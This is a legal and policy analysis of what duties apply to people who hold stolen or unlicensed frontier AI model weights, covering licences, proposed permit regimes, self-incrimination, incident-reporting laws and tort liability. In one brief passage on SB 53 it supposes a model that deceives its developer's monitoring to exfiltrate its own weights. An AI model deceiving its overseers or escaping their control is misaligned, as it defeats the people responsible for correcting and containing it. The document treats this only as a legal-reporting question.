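If the hospital company removes the model's refusals, it breaches its contract, and A can end the licence. B can remove them without breaking any promise to A. Under trade secret law, A can probably get a court order barring B from using the model at all, but A has no right to demand only that B keep the safeguards.

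B also has little reason to be careful, because the theft laws make it liable for taking and using the weights whether or not it removes the refusals. Removing them might matter if somebody got hurt, but it wouldn't breach a licence.

A could bind B to the licence's safety rules by making them terms of a settlement of their dispute, because B would have agreed to the settlement.

A thief can owe fewer specific safety duties than a paying customer but face much heavier penalties for having the model. If the hospital company breaches its licence, it will usually owe compensation for A's losses, which may be small if the breach mainly harms somebody else. B risks prosecution and a very large fine.

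### When a licensee breaches or its licence ends

The hospital company could become an unauthorised holder without stealing anything, if it breaches the licence and the developer terminates it. Under Meta's terms, a breach allows the developer to terminate the licence but doesn't end it automatically. Until the developer terminates, the company is still a licensee and owes every duty in the licence.

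Once A terminates the licence, the company must delete the weights and stop using them. But the Llama terms list only three sections that survive termination: the disclaimer of warranties, the limit on Meta's liability, and the choice of California law and courts. The use policy is not among them. On a literal reading, a former licensee that keeps running the model is breaking its duty to delete the weights but may no longer have a contractual duty to keep the safeguards.

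A could reply that the company accepts the terms again whenever it uses the model, but that is hard to reconcile with A having withdrawn its permission. A court might decide that the company can't escape the use policy by refusing to delete the weights, but the wording is open to dispute. A could avoid the problem by stating in its licences that the use restrictions last as long as the licensee has a copy.

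Even without that clause, A has a stronger case against a former licensee than against B, because A knows who the licensee is and can sue it for breaching the duty to delete. If the weights are still secret, trade secret law probably applies too, because the licensee received them under a duty to limit their use. The crime of possessing stolen trade secrets fits less well, since the licensee originally had permission. A former licensee may therefore have more contractual duties than B but a lower risk of prosecution.

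Some licences also provide for technical enforcement. In its earlier RAIL licence, BigScience reserved the right to restrict uses that break the terms, "remotely or otherwise", though that right is of little use against a copy on private hardware.

California has turned one licence duty into a statutory duty. Its AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the system able to add these markers. As Henderson and Lemley describe, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed this ability, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

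A former licensee must therefore stop under both the act and its contract. This duty doesn't apply to B, because B has no licence for A to revoke. B would have to include the markers only if it counted as a provider itself, which requires more than a million monthly users.

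## Should duties follow the weights or the holder's authorisation?

Developer A's model has the same abilities on A's servers, Firm B's servers and Person C's home computer, but the holders are very different. A has a security team and a regulator, B prefers not to ask about its customers, and C believes anyone may use the model for free. A lawmaker could attach safety duties to the weights, to the companies with the means and permission to run them, or to whoever controls a particular decision about the model.

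Each option has serious advocates. Most of them wrote about published models or firms that lawfully modify someone else's model, so applying their arguments to B and C requires inference.

### The case for weight-based duties

A model's danger comes from what it can do, and copying the files doesn't change that. LawAI, a legal research institute, made the related argument to a California working group on frontier models that advanced models pose special challenges because of their own characteristics, not because of their creators or users. LawAI was explaining why some laws should treat these models as a separate category, not proposing a rule on possession. But if it is right about the source of the danger, a safety rule that stops applying when the files change hands looks arbitrary.

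The clearest proposal for a possession rule is a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through it section by section in *RTFB* (2024). The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of concern. High-concern systems, which include any at or very near the frontier, would need separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Each permit to possess weights would cover only one set. A new federal agency would decide whether to grant it, considering how well the applicant prevents theft and ensures that only other permit holders can get access.

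B has no permit, so under this scheme it would be in breach from the day it received the files, even if it never fine-tuned or sold anything. C would apparently be in breach too, despite acting in good faith. The group issued a new version in 2025 that bases permits on independent private audits, according to Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025). Congress has enacted neither version.

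The consultancy Gladstone AI wrote an action plan for the US State Department in 2024, and Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the first version of the bill as matching one part of that plan. But the plan puts most duties on developers and publishers. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* reports that the plan recommends that the authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail sentences. Such a ban would cover an activist who leaked A's model, but not B, which keeps its copy private.

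The plan's summary, *Defense in Depth* by Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), also calls for a liability regime that could determine culpability "across all levels of the AI supply chain". A law based on that phrase could cover a buyer like B, although the summary doesn't propose an offence of possession. According to Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the full plan gives the creators of AI systems a duty to safeguard their weights, but rejects controls on distributing or using models that are already open, on the ground that such controls don't work. If that is right, a possession rule has to take effect before copies spread.

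The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that relies mainly on controlling hardware. It would limit training and require large collections of AI chips to be monitored. Such an agreement could cover B through the chips it needs, without anyone having to prove where B's weights came from.

Many countries already make it a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, did the same for AI models optimised to produce such images, an offence that *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) mentions in a note. Those models have no legitimate purpose, but A's model can also debug software and summarise medical research. A law on frontier weights would have to identify dangerous models by size or ability,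 and either test would cover many useful ones.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may not be a large obstacle in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that it likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But the paper also regards limits on releasing models openly as a prior restraint, a government restriction on expression before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. A ban covering only weights that the developer had never released would avoid much of this problem, because developers could still publish their own models.

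A rule based only on possession would treat C the same as B. Lawmakers could avoid this by punishing only people who know that they hold the weights without permission. That rule would follow the weights to every later holder but would also depend on the holder being unauthorised, so lawmakers don't have to choose strictly between the two approaches.

### The case for duties on companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think frontier safety laws should cover the large companies that build the most powerful systems. As an example, they suggest a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending, and B would fall far below it.

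They argue, in part, that a model's properties are a poor basis for deciding whom to regulate. The computing power used in training has become a weaker guide to what a model can do, because some models improve a great deal when given more time to work on an answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly too small for California's vetoed SB 1047 to cover.

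Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a frontier model's safety depends largely on the organisation around it, through continuous monitoring, staff vetting and internal security. They think this makes frontier AI more like banking than drugs. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

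On this view, theft is mainly something the developer should prevent. One example is a company that guards an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, also focuses on developers. It would make them liable for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, partly because no victim or downstream firm could absorb or insure losses on that scale.

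The banking comparison makes it seem pointless to give B the duties of a large developer, because B has no safety department for a regulator to inspect. It also shows that if A's monitoring and staff make the model reasonably safe, a theft gives B the model without those safeguards. It therefore makes more sense to forbid B from running the model than to ask B to rebuild A's organisation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models outside the largest companies. They write that if such models became widespread, strict rules on "use and possession" might be necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They admit they have no very good answer. They imagine smaller developers catching up in the future, but a theft could put a frontier model in a small firm's hands today.

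Laws based on authorisation can also use licences. In *Policy Approaches*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed possible restrictions on model weights in 2024, including licensing requirements for firms that get access. It recommended that the government first collect better evidence on the risks of published weights.

Since licence conditions can't bind B, the usual solution is a separate offence of acting without a licence. An unlicensed surgeon commits a crime by operating, even though they have no licence conditions to break. The permit scheme in the Center for AI Policy's bill appears to work the same way.

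### The case for duties that follow control

Buytaert (2026), founder of the open-source software project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that people should answer for the choices they control. He is writing about open-weight models, which different organisations may train, host and build into products. He would make developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Hosting sites would be responsible for showing where files came from and whether they are intact, product builders for what a system can do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse.

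Theft divides control over a model much as publication does, except that A didn't choose to give up control. B decides whether to fine-tune the model, who can use it and what to record. C decides only what to do with one copy. A website that hosts leaked weights decides whether to check the uploader's claim to have permission. If duties follow control, B would take on most of A's duties for running the model, and C would take on very few. A would remain responsible for the security it controlled.

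This approach has the advantage of putting each duty on someone who can still prevent the harm. It also avoids the question of whether fine-tuning makes B a "developer".

Hacker and Holweg propose a similar rule for modified models, in which duties grow with the extent of the modification and the likelihood and severity of harm. Williams and colleagues are more hesitant about regulating people who modify models, because there are so many of them and heavy rules could stifle useful work. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer to limit risky modifications. They would regulate modifiers directly only where their changes could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

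B arguably meets that condition more clearly than most lawful modifiers, because A has no way to limit B's modifications.

How much an unauthorised holder modifies a model is a poor guide to how dangerous that holder is. Suppose B sold access to A's model without changing it. Williams and colleagues' proposals wouldn't cover B, because they exclude people who use a model as it is. Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, leaving the model unchanged would count in B's favour.

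Control is a better guide. It helps show how B should run the model, but it doesn't settle whether B should be running it at all.

### Would a thief obey a safety law?

One objection to imposing duties on holders of stolen weights is that someone willing to buy them may not care about a safety statute. This is probably true of a foreign intelligence agency or a determined criminal group.

But many unauthorised holders are not like that. C might well cooperate after learning the truth, and a hospital company that keeps a model after its licence ends has a reputation and assets to protect. Once a wide leak has ended trade secret protection, a safety law might be the only law binding many holders, and they have given no sign that they would ignore it.

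A safety law could also affect B by adding penalties for its most dangerous choices, which theft law doesn't do. American gun law deals with a similar problem by adding at least five years to the sentence of someone who carries a gun during a drug trafficking crime. Congress wanted to give drug dealers, who were already breaking the law, a reason to leave the gun at home. Lawmakers could likewise add a penalty for removing safeguards from a stolen model, or for selling access to one that has no safeguards. How much this would deter B depends on its chances of getting caught, which may be small.

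### Does a duty of safe handling make possession look lawful?

A statute that required B to secure its weights and test them every year might seem to give B an approved way to hold stolen property.

The law often regulates conduct that it also forbids. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a man who sold illegal liquor still had to file a tax return. The decision did not make his business legal. A safety statute could state that complying with it gives the holder no right to the weights and no defence to a claim for theft.

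This wouldn't remove every risk. B could advertise its compliance to customers, or cite its safety record when asking a court to let it keep using the model for a royalty. And if an agency accepted B's reports year after year without acting on them, people might reasonably conclude that the government tolerated B's business.

These problems arise mainly from duties based on the assumption that B will keep the model. A duty to secure the weights until B surrenders or deletes them doesn't depend on that assumption.

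### Can B comply without A's documents?

Williams and colleagues warn that those who modify a model may be unable to find or reduce its risks if they lack information about the original. B lacks A's safety test results and training records, so it may not know which dangerous abilities A discovered or which safeguards A considered essential.

B is better placed to test a modified model than many lawful modifiers, because it has the weights themselves. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the original developer should test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier should test the changed version in the setting where people will use it. B could keep an unmodified copy of the weights it bought, run the same prompts through both versions, and see whether the modification caused a harmful answer.

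B still couldn't obtain A's half of the testing and would have to repeat it at considerable expense. A lawmaker might have little sympathy, because B created the difficulty by buying a stolen model. If the duty then acts as a ban, as some of the EU's duties would, that is an acceptable result for someone who shouldn't have the model.

It would be harsher on C, who did nothing dishonest and can't afford to test a frontier model. But many duties require no documents. Anyone can refrain from sharing a file, and most people can delete one.

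### Can a law make holders report themselves?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Filling in a form can count as giving evidence, so *Haynes v. United States* is relevant to a duty to register or report.

Haynes had a sawed-off shotgun. Federal law required people to register such guns, but exempted most people who had made or acquired them lawfully. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the law, and registering meant telling the government that they had. The Supreme Court held in 1968 that someone in this position could use the privilege against self-incrimination as a complete defence to a charge of failing to register, or of possessing an unregistered gun.

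Congress rewrote the law the same year. It moved the duty to register to makers, importers and people who transfer guns, and barred the government from using the information they gave to prosecute them for earlier or simultaneous offences. Someone who only held an unregistered gun no longer had to tell the government anything, but possessing it remained a crime. The Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971), which concerned hand grenades.

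Another 1971 case, *California v. Byers*, allowed California to require any driver involved in an accident to stop and give their name and address. Four justices reasoned that the law regulated the driving public and wasn't aimed at a group suspected of crime. A fifth agreed with the result for different reasons.

A duty on everyone who runs a powerful model to report serious incidents would be closer to the law in *Byers*, while a duty that applied only to unauthorised holders would be closer to the one in *Haynes*. The amendment suggested earlier to the definition of a frontier developer would raise the problem in *Haynes*, because an individual who filed a transparency report under it would be admitting to knowingly deploying a model without authorisation.

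As a company, Firm B can't use this defence. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the president and sole shareholder of two companies had to hand over the companies' records even though they might incriminate him, but that the government could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them. If B were a sole trader, it could probably refuse to report. A promise of immunity would solve the problem if it prevented prosecutors from using the report and anything they learned from it.

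Duties to store weights safely or delete them are easier to defend, because they require no statement to the government. A duty to surrender them falls somewhere in between, because handing over a hard drive can amount to admitting possession, though courts may allow the demand if the authorities can already show that the person has the drive. In *Baltimore v. Bouknight* (1990), the Supreme Court went further and held that a mother could not use the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid producing a child whom a court had placed in her care under supervision. That reasoning would apply better to a former licensee, who accepted A's conditions along with the weights, than to a thief.

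European law draws the line differently. The European Court of Human Rights treats the right not to incriminate oneself as part of a fair trial. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), it found a violation because prosecutors had used answers that government inspectors had forced a company executive to give. But it said the right doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. Weights on a server seem to be material of this kind. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), the court also allowed a law requiring car owners to say who was driving when a speed camera caught their vehicle, partly because people who keep cars accept some regulation.

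Companies have more protection against self-incrimination in the EU than in the United States. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand documents from a company in a competition investigation, but could not force it to give answers that admitted a breach. The same court recognised a broader right to silence for individuals in *DB v. Consob* (2021), where the penalties were criminal in nature. If a rule like the one in *Orkem* applied to AI, B might have to hand over its records about the model but not have to say whether it knew the weights were stolen.

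### Cars, guns, pathogens and personal data

Legislators have had to decide before what to require of people who hold dangerous or stolen things.

The driver of a stolen car must obey speed limits and stop after an accident, because traffic laws bind whoever is driving. Other duties bind particular people. The manufacturer has to meet safety standards, and the owner usually has to register the car. Buytaert also uses cars as a model for AI law, because separate rules govern those who make them and those who drive them. But model weights, unlike a car, can be copied. A thief can't drive a stolen car after the police return it to its owner, but if B returns A's files, B may still have copies, and so may everyone B sold them to.

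American law binds whoever possesses a machine gun, short-barrelled shotgun or similar weapon. Possessing one that isn't registered to the holder can mean up to ten years in prison, and *Freed* held that prosecutors needn't prove the holder knew it was unregistered. *Staples v. United States* (1994) later required them to prove that the holder knew about the features that bring the weapon under the law. C, who knows that the files are a frontier model, could be convicted under a similar rule for weights. But the comparison fails because each gun can have its own serial number and register entry, while copies of a file are identical and one holder can make a thousand in an afternoon.

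Dangerous pathogens are more like weights because they can multiply. In the United States, anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens and toxins must register, and knowingly possessing one without the required registration is punishable by up to five years in prison. Registered laboratories must follow security plans and report any theft or loss. The rules also cover accidental holders, such as a diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample. It generally doesn't have to register, as long as it reports the discovery, keeps the sample secure, and destroys or transfers it within seven days.

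That exemption would suit C well. But growing and moving a pathogen takes skill and equipment, while anyone with enough storage can copy model weights and send them abroad. The closest equivalent to weights is a pathogen's genetic sequence stored as data, and the registration rules don't restrict possession of that.

Stolen personal data, like stolen weights, can be copied without limit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. Storing data counts as processing. The definition of a controller doesn't require the data to have been obtained lawfully, so on its wording a firm that buys a stolen customer list must keep it secure and report a breach if somebody steals it again. The firm must also erase the list, because it has no lawful basis for using it. People who process data for purely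 personal or household purposes are exempt, so someone like C would normally be exempt.

British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly keep personal data without the consent of the controller it came from. The penalty is only a fine, but the offence shows that a law can forbid keeping a copy as well as taking one.

The GDPR comparison has limits too. Personal data can hurt someone as soon as another person reads it, while a frontier model does nothing until somebody runs it on enough hardware. The people in a stolen customer list also have their own rights and can complain to a regulator, but the people B's customers might harm don't know they are at risk. Erasing one copy of the data, like deleting one copy of a model, doesn't affect the others.

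### Which duties make sense for B and C

These comparisons suggest that lawmakers should choose the holder separately for each type of duty.

| Type of duty | Does it make sense for B? | Does it make sense for C? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the model to cause serious harm | Yes | Yes |
| Don't sell access or pass on copies | Yes | Yes, once C knows the weights are stolen |
| Store the weights safely | Yes, until B surrenders or deletes them | Yes, for a short period after C finds out |
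| Test the model and publish a safety framework | No | No |
| Report holding the weights | Yes for a company, but an individual would need immunity | Yes after C finds out, with immunity |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, if the duty applies to everyone who runs such a model | Only if C's use causes an incident |
| Surrender or delete the weights | Yes, immediately | Yes, within a fixed period after C finds out |

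Bans on harmful use should follow the weights, because it is reasonable to expect any holder to obey them and doing so requires no special resources. Criminal law already contains many of these bans. The ban on selling access is more important for B than for A, because B's customers could otherwise use an unguarded model that A would never have offered them.

Testing doesn't make sense for B or C. It is meant to help a company decide whether and how to offer a model, and B shouldn't be offering A's model at all. Tests might still prevent some harm if B ignored the ban, but a firm that breaks the main rule is unlikely to spend heavily on complying with a secondary one. When setting the penalty, a court could still consider any precautions B took.

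Safe storage matters most when few copies exist. If B has one of only three unauthorised copies, a second theft from its server could greatly increase the danger, but guarding B's copy achieves almost nothing once the model is on popular download sites.

Wiping a server can destroy evidence, so a deletion duty should require B to isolate its copies and wait for instructions, as suggested earlier. C is unlikely to be a suspect, so C would only need to stop using the files and delete them by a deadline. The seven days that American rules give diagnostic laboratories would be a reasonable starting point.

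C would also need protection for cooperating. American law on child sexual abuse images gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A similar defence for weights would encourage C to come forward and might help investigators find the source of the leak.

After a very wide leak, even a deletion duty becomes hard to justify for people like C. Before governments block a model's release, Buytaert would have them ask whether doing so would meaningfully reduce the danger, and the same question applies to a duty to delete. If 50,000 people have the files, one person's deletion makes very little difference. Checking that everyone had complied would mean searching private computers, which is close to the threat to liberty that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. Bans on harmful use and on selling unguarded access would still make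 sense, because they target the people most likely to turn a leaked copy into a danger for others.

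## After a theft: what the developer must report and who pays for harm

After somebody steals its model, Developer A still has a legal duty to protect its remaining copies, and it may have to report the theft to a government. If the stolen model injures people, they may sue A for guarding it badly, and they can sue Firm B for what B did with it.

No court appears to have decided a claim over harm done with stolen weights, so the conclusions about liability below are inferences from general rules.

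### When A must report the theft

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, these include unauthorised access to weights and their removal, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone does not count.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. According to National Law Review, it required developers to report the theft or escape of weights even if nobody was hurt. The 2026 amendments adopted California's condition that someone be hurt, as the text from the New York State Senate shows.

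Two bills in Congress would cover the theft itself. The FRONTIER bill, as introduced in the House, has nearly the same list as SB 53 but would cover stolen weights without requiring death or injury. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in June, would also cover attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

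| Rule | Does a theft alone trigger a report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | No | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER bill | Yes | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | Yes, and so does a credible attempt | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |
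| EU AI Act | Probably not | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes | 5 days | The same |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The FRONTIER bill also uses a reasonable-belief standard.

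Suppose A discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied its weights. On 1 September one of B's customers uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. A learns on 10 September that its model was involved. The FRONTIER bill would have required a report by 4 March, and the AI Incident Reporting bill by 8 March. New York's deadline would be 13 September and California's 25 September, both more than six months after A discovered the theft.

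SB 53 has a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents. If A heard in April that the buyer was planning an attack, the theft would still not be reportable under that rule. Nobody had been injured yet, so the theft was not yet a critical safety incident.

One exception is that SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. If A's model smuggled out its own weights by deceiving A's monitoring system, A would probably have to report it, though A might not have to report a human burglar taking the same files.

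The injury condition does spare regulators some trivial reports. Without it, "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder. A narrower trigger, such as evidence that somebody has probably copied the weights, would also prevent such reports, and officials would still hear about the theft before anyone got hurt.

A may know very little about what B has done to the model. When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, her memo said that a report about a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. That phrase fits a thief as well as a lawful customer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes this passage of the memo.

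The AI Incident Reporting bill might require B to report too. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a covered model, including by fine-tuning, in a way that the Secretary decides "causes the model to meet a threshold". A's model probably met any such threshold before B modified it, so B could argue that the changes didn't cause the model to meet it. If the Secretary based a threshold on what a model will actually do for a user, B might have caused the model to meet it by removing the refusals.

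The bill would also ease the problem of self-incrimination. Nobody could use a report in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it, although the developer could still be held liable based on evidence from other sources.

### Reporting and security duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires A to report serious incidents if A has placed the model on the EU market. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft probably does not qualify until it leads to such a result.

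The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models partly fills this gap. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the removal of its weights, within five days of learning about it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. It is unclear when an irreversible theft would count as resolved.

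The Act also requires A to protect the model and its hardware, and signatories to the code must name the kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The duty to protect the model continues after a theft, since a second thief could put more copies into circulation. But the code's security commitment lasts only until the weights are publicly available for download or the developer securely deletes them. The code doesn't specify who must have published the weights, so if a thief posted A's weights on a popular site, the commitment for that model would apparently end.

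### What B owes the people it harms

B's lack of a licence does not protect B from liability in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. The duty doesn't come from a contract. The paper discusses developers and leaves fine-tuners and users for later work, but the same duty covers B and Person C.

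If the family of the patient who died sued B for negligence, they would have to show that B owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that they suffered a loss. B created the risk when it removed the model's refusals and sold access without checking its customers. If other companies screen customers and monitor use, B's failure to do so would be strong evidence of carelessness.

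The theft by itself is not strong evidence that B was negligent. Courts treat breaking a statute as strong evidence of negligence when the statute is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Trade secret law is meant to protect A's business, not hospital patients, so the family would still have to show how B was careless in running the model.

B could argue that its customer's crime, rather than its own conduct, caused the harm. Courts generally accept this argument only when the crime was unforeseeable, and B would struggle to say that about a customer who bought access to a model because it didn't refuse requests.

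Proving that the model contributed to the attack could be harder. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, victims may never learn that AI was involved, and B has little reason to keep logs. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes how courts respond to such gaps. It cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court said that if a negligent act made a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a court could infer that the negligence caused it. This would help the family if B had obviously been careless.

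Victims who lost only money would have a weaker claim. Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and the "economic loss rule" often prevents people from recovering purely financial losses. If B's customer used the model to steal money from a bank account, the victim might have to rely on another kind of claim.

If B knowingly helped a customer commit a crime, the family could also sue it for aiding an intentional wrong. General knowledge that some customers are criminals may not be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim under an anti-terrorism statute against social media companies whose services Islamic State had used, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the group's attack. B would be in a worse position than those companies if it advertised to criminals or helped a criminal get the model to work. If B knowingly ignored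 a serious risk, a court could also award punitive damages on top of compensation.

C has the same general duty but much less potential liability, because possessing the weights injures nobody. C could be liable for carelessly letting the model control a computer system that then hurt someone, just as C could be with a lawful copy.

### Could B be liable without being careless?

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, even after taking every reasonable precaution. This rule is called strict liability, and it traditionally covers activities such as storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

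Running A's model without refusals might meet this test if the model can help people design biological weapons. But van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add new activities to the list. Courts also usually refuse to apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

That second limit helps B less than it would help a gun manufacturer. B's customers send prompts while the weights stay on B's servers, so B is still running the model when the harm occurs. However, courts also require the danger to come from the activity itself, and B could argue that it came from its customers' misuse. B could also argue that keeping the refusals would have made the model reasonably safe, but that would support an ordinary negligence claim instead.

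Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for dangerous AI abilities more generally. He argues that the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and that developers who had to pay for every misuse might withhold useful features. He also expects dangerous abilities to become widespread, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, replies that negligence law works badly when no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent.

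The worry about discouraging useful services matters little for B, because the public can get most of the benefits from lawful models. A legislature could make B strictly liable for physical harm without discouraging anything it wants to encourage, although B might not have the money to pay.

### When A may have to pay for a thief's crime

If B is bankrupt or nobody can find it, victims are likely to seek compensation from A. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer whose poor security lets an insider steal the model and use it to kill many people. He concludes that American negligence law would apply, but product liability law wouldn't, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy. He reaches the same conclusion about weights that an adversary intercepts on the way to a government for testing, and about a developer that gives a copy to an outside tester without checking whether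 the tester is trustworthy.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the anthrax letters mailed in 2001. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida, died after inhaling the bacteria. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, claiming that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories and that their security had been inadequate. The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

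In *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling such materials owes the public reasonable care to prevent unauthorised people from getting them. A criminal's involvement did not remove this duty, because the security was there to prevent theft. The complaint also alleged that samples had been going missing since 1992, which made another loss easier to foresee.

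This decided only whether the case could go ahead. The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back, and the widow still had to prove that poor security caused her husband's death. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million, so that question never went to trial.

Courts demand less of people who own ordinary objects. Florida Legal Blog (2010) reports a case in which a man injured by a stolen car sued the dealership it was stolen from. His security expert said better precautions would have prevented the theft, but the dealership won after arguing that it was unforeseeable. Other courts have protected gun owners. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), which Ramakrishnan cites, North Carolina's highest court held that possessing a lawful but dangerous item doesn't make the owner automatically liable when somebody else takes it and commits a crime.

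A's weights are probably closer to the anthrax than to the car if the model could seriously help someone plan a mass attack. A could hardly argue that the theft was unforeseeable, since RAND and other experts have warned about it for years and SB 53 requires large developers to plan for it. But weights, unlike anthrax, do nothing until someone runs them. For a weaker model, a court could reasonably follow the car case.

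Even if A owed a duty of care, a victim would face other obstacles:

- A may have taken reasonable care. Matching the rest of the industry would help A's defence but would not guarantee success, since a whole industry can be careless.
- Better security may not have stopped the thief. This is a strong defence if a capable state agency carried out the theft.
- The stolen model may have made no difference. If a free model would have helped the attacker just as much, A's carelessness did not cause the harm.

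A may also have a duty to act after the theft. The American Law Institute's summary includes a duty of reasonable care for anyone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm, even if that conduct wasn't careless. This rule might require A to tell the authorities what the model can do or warn people in particular danger. If A kept quiet to protect its share price and the stolen copy then caused a death, A's silence could be a separate ground for liability.

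Liability could also give A a reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for evidence about their products' risks. If A traced B's copy and linked it to an attack, A would be collecting evidence that the victims could use against it.

The AI Incident Reporting bill would reduce this problem by keeping reports, and material created solely to prepare them, out of lawsuits against the developer. Victims could probably still obtain A's wider investigation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but a court could still order A to hand over the same information.

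### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

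B is an obvious defendant. Manufacturers include anyone who develops a product or markets it under their own name, and the definition has no stated requirement that they have permission. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer. Removing a model's refusals could well be a substantial modification.

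Only individuals can claim, and they don't need to be B's customers. They can claim for death, injury, damage to most private property and loss of private data. A court must presume that the product was defective if it didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if B refused to disclose relevant evidence. Any breach of the AI Act's safety rules could therefore help victims win, although B could try to rebut the presumption.

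A has a good defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. The previous directive, from 1985, contained a similar defence. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice said that defence mainly covered cases where someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process. A theft from A's servers fits that description closely.

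The defence is less certain if A already sells access to the same model in the EU. A victim could argue that A had placed the model on the market. A would reply that it had marketed an online service with safeguards and never supplied the copy that caused the damage. It could add that the defect, a lack of refusals, appeared only after B changed the model. A would probably win on these facts, but the directive has no clear rule for two copies of the same software when the developer supplied only one.

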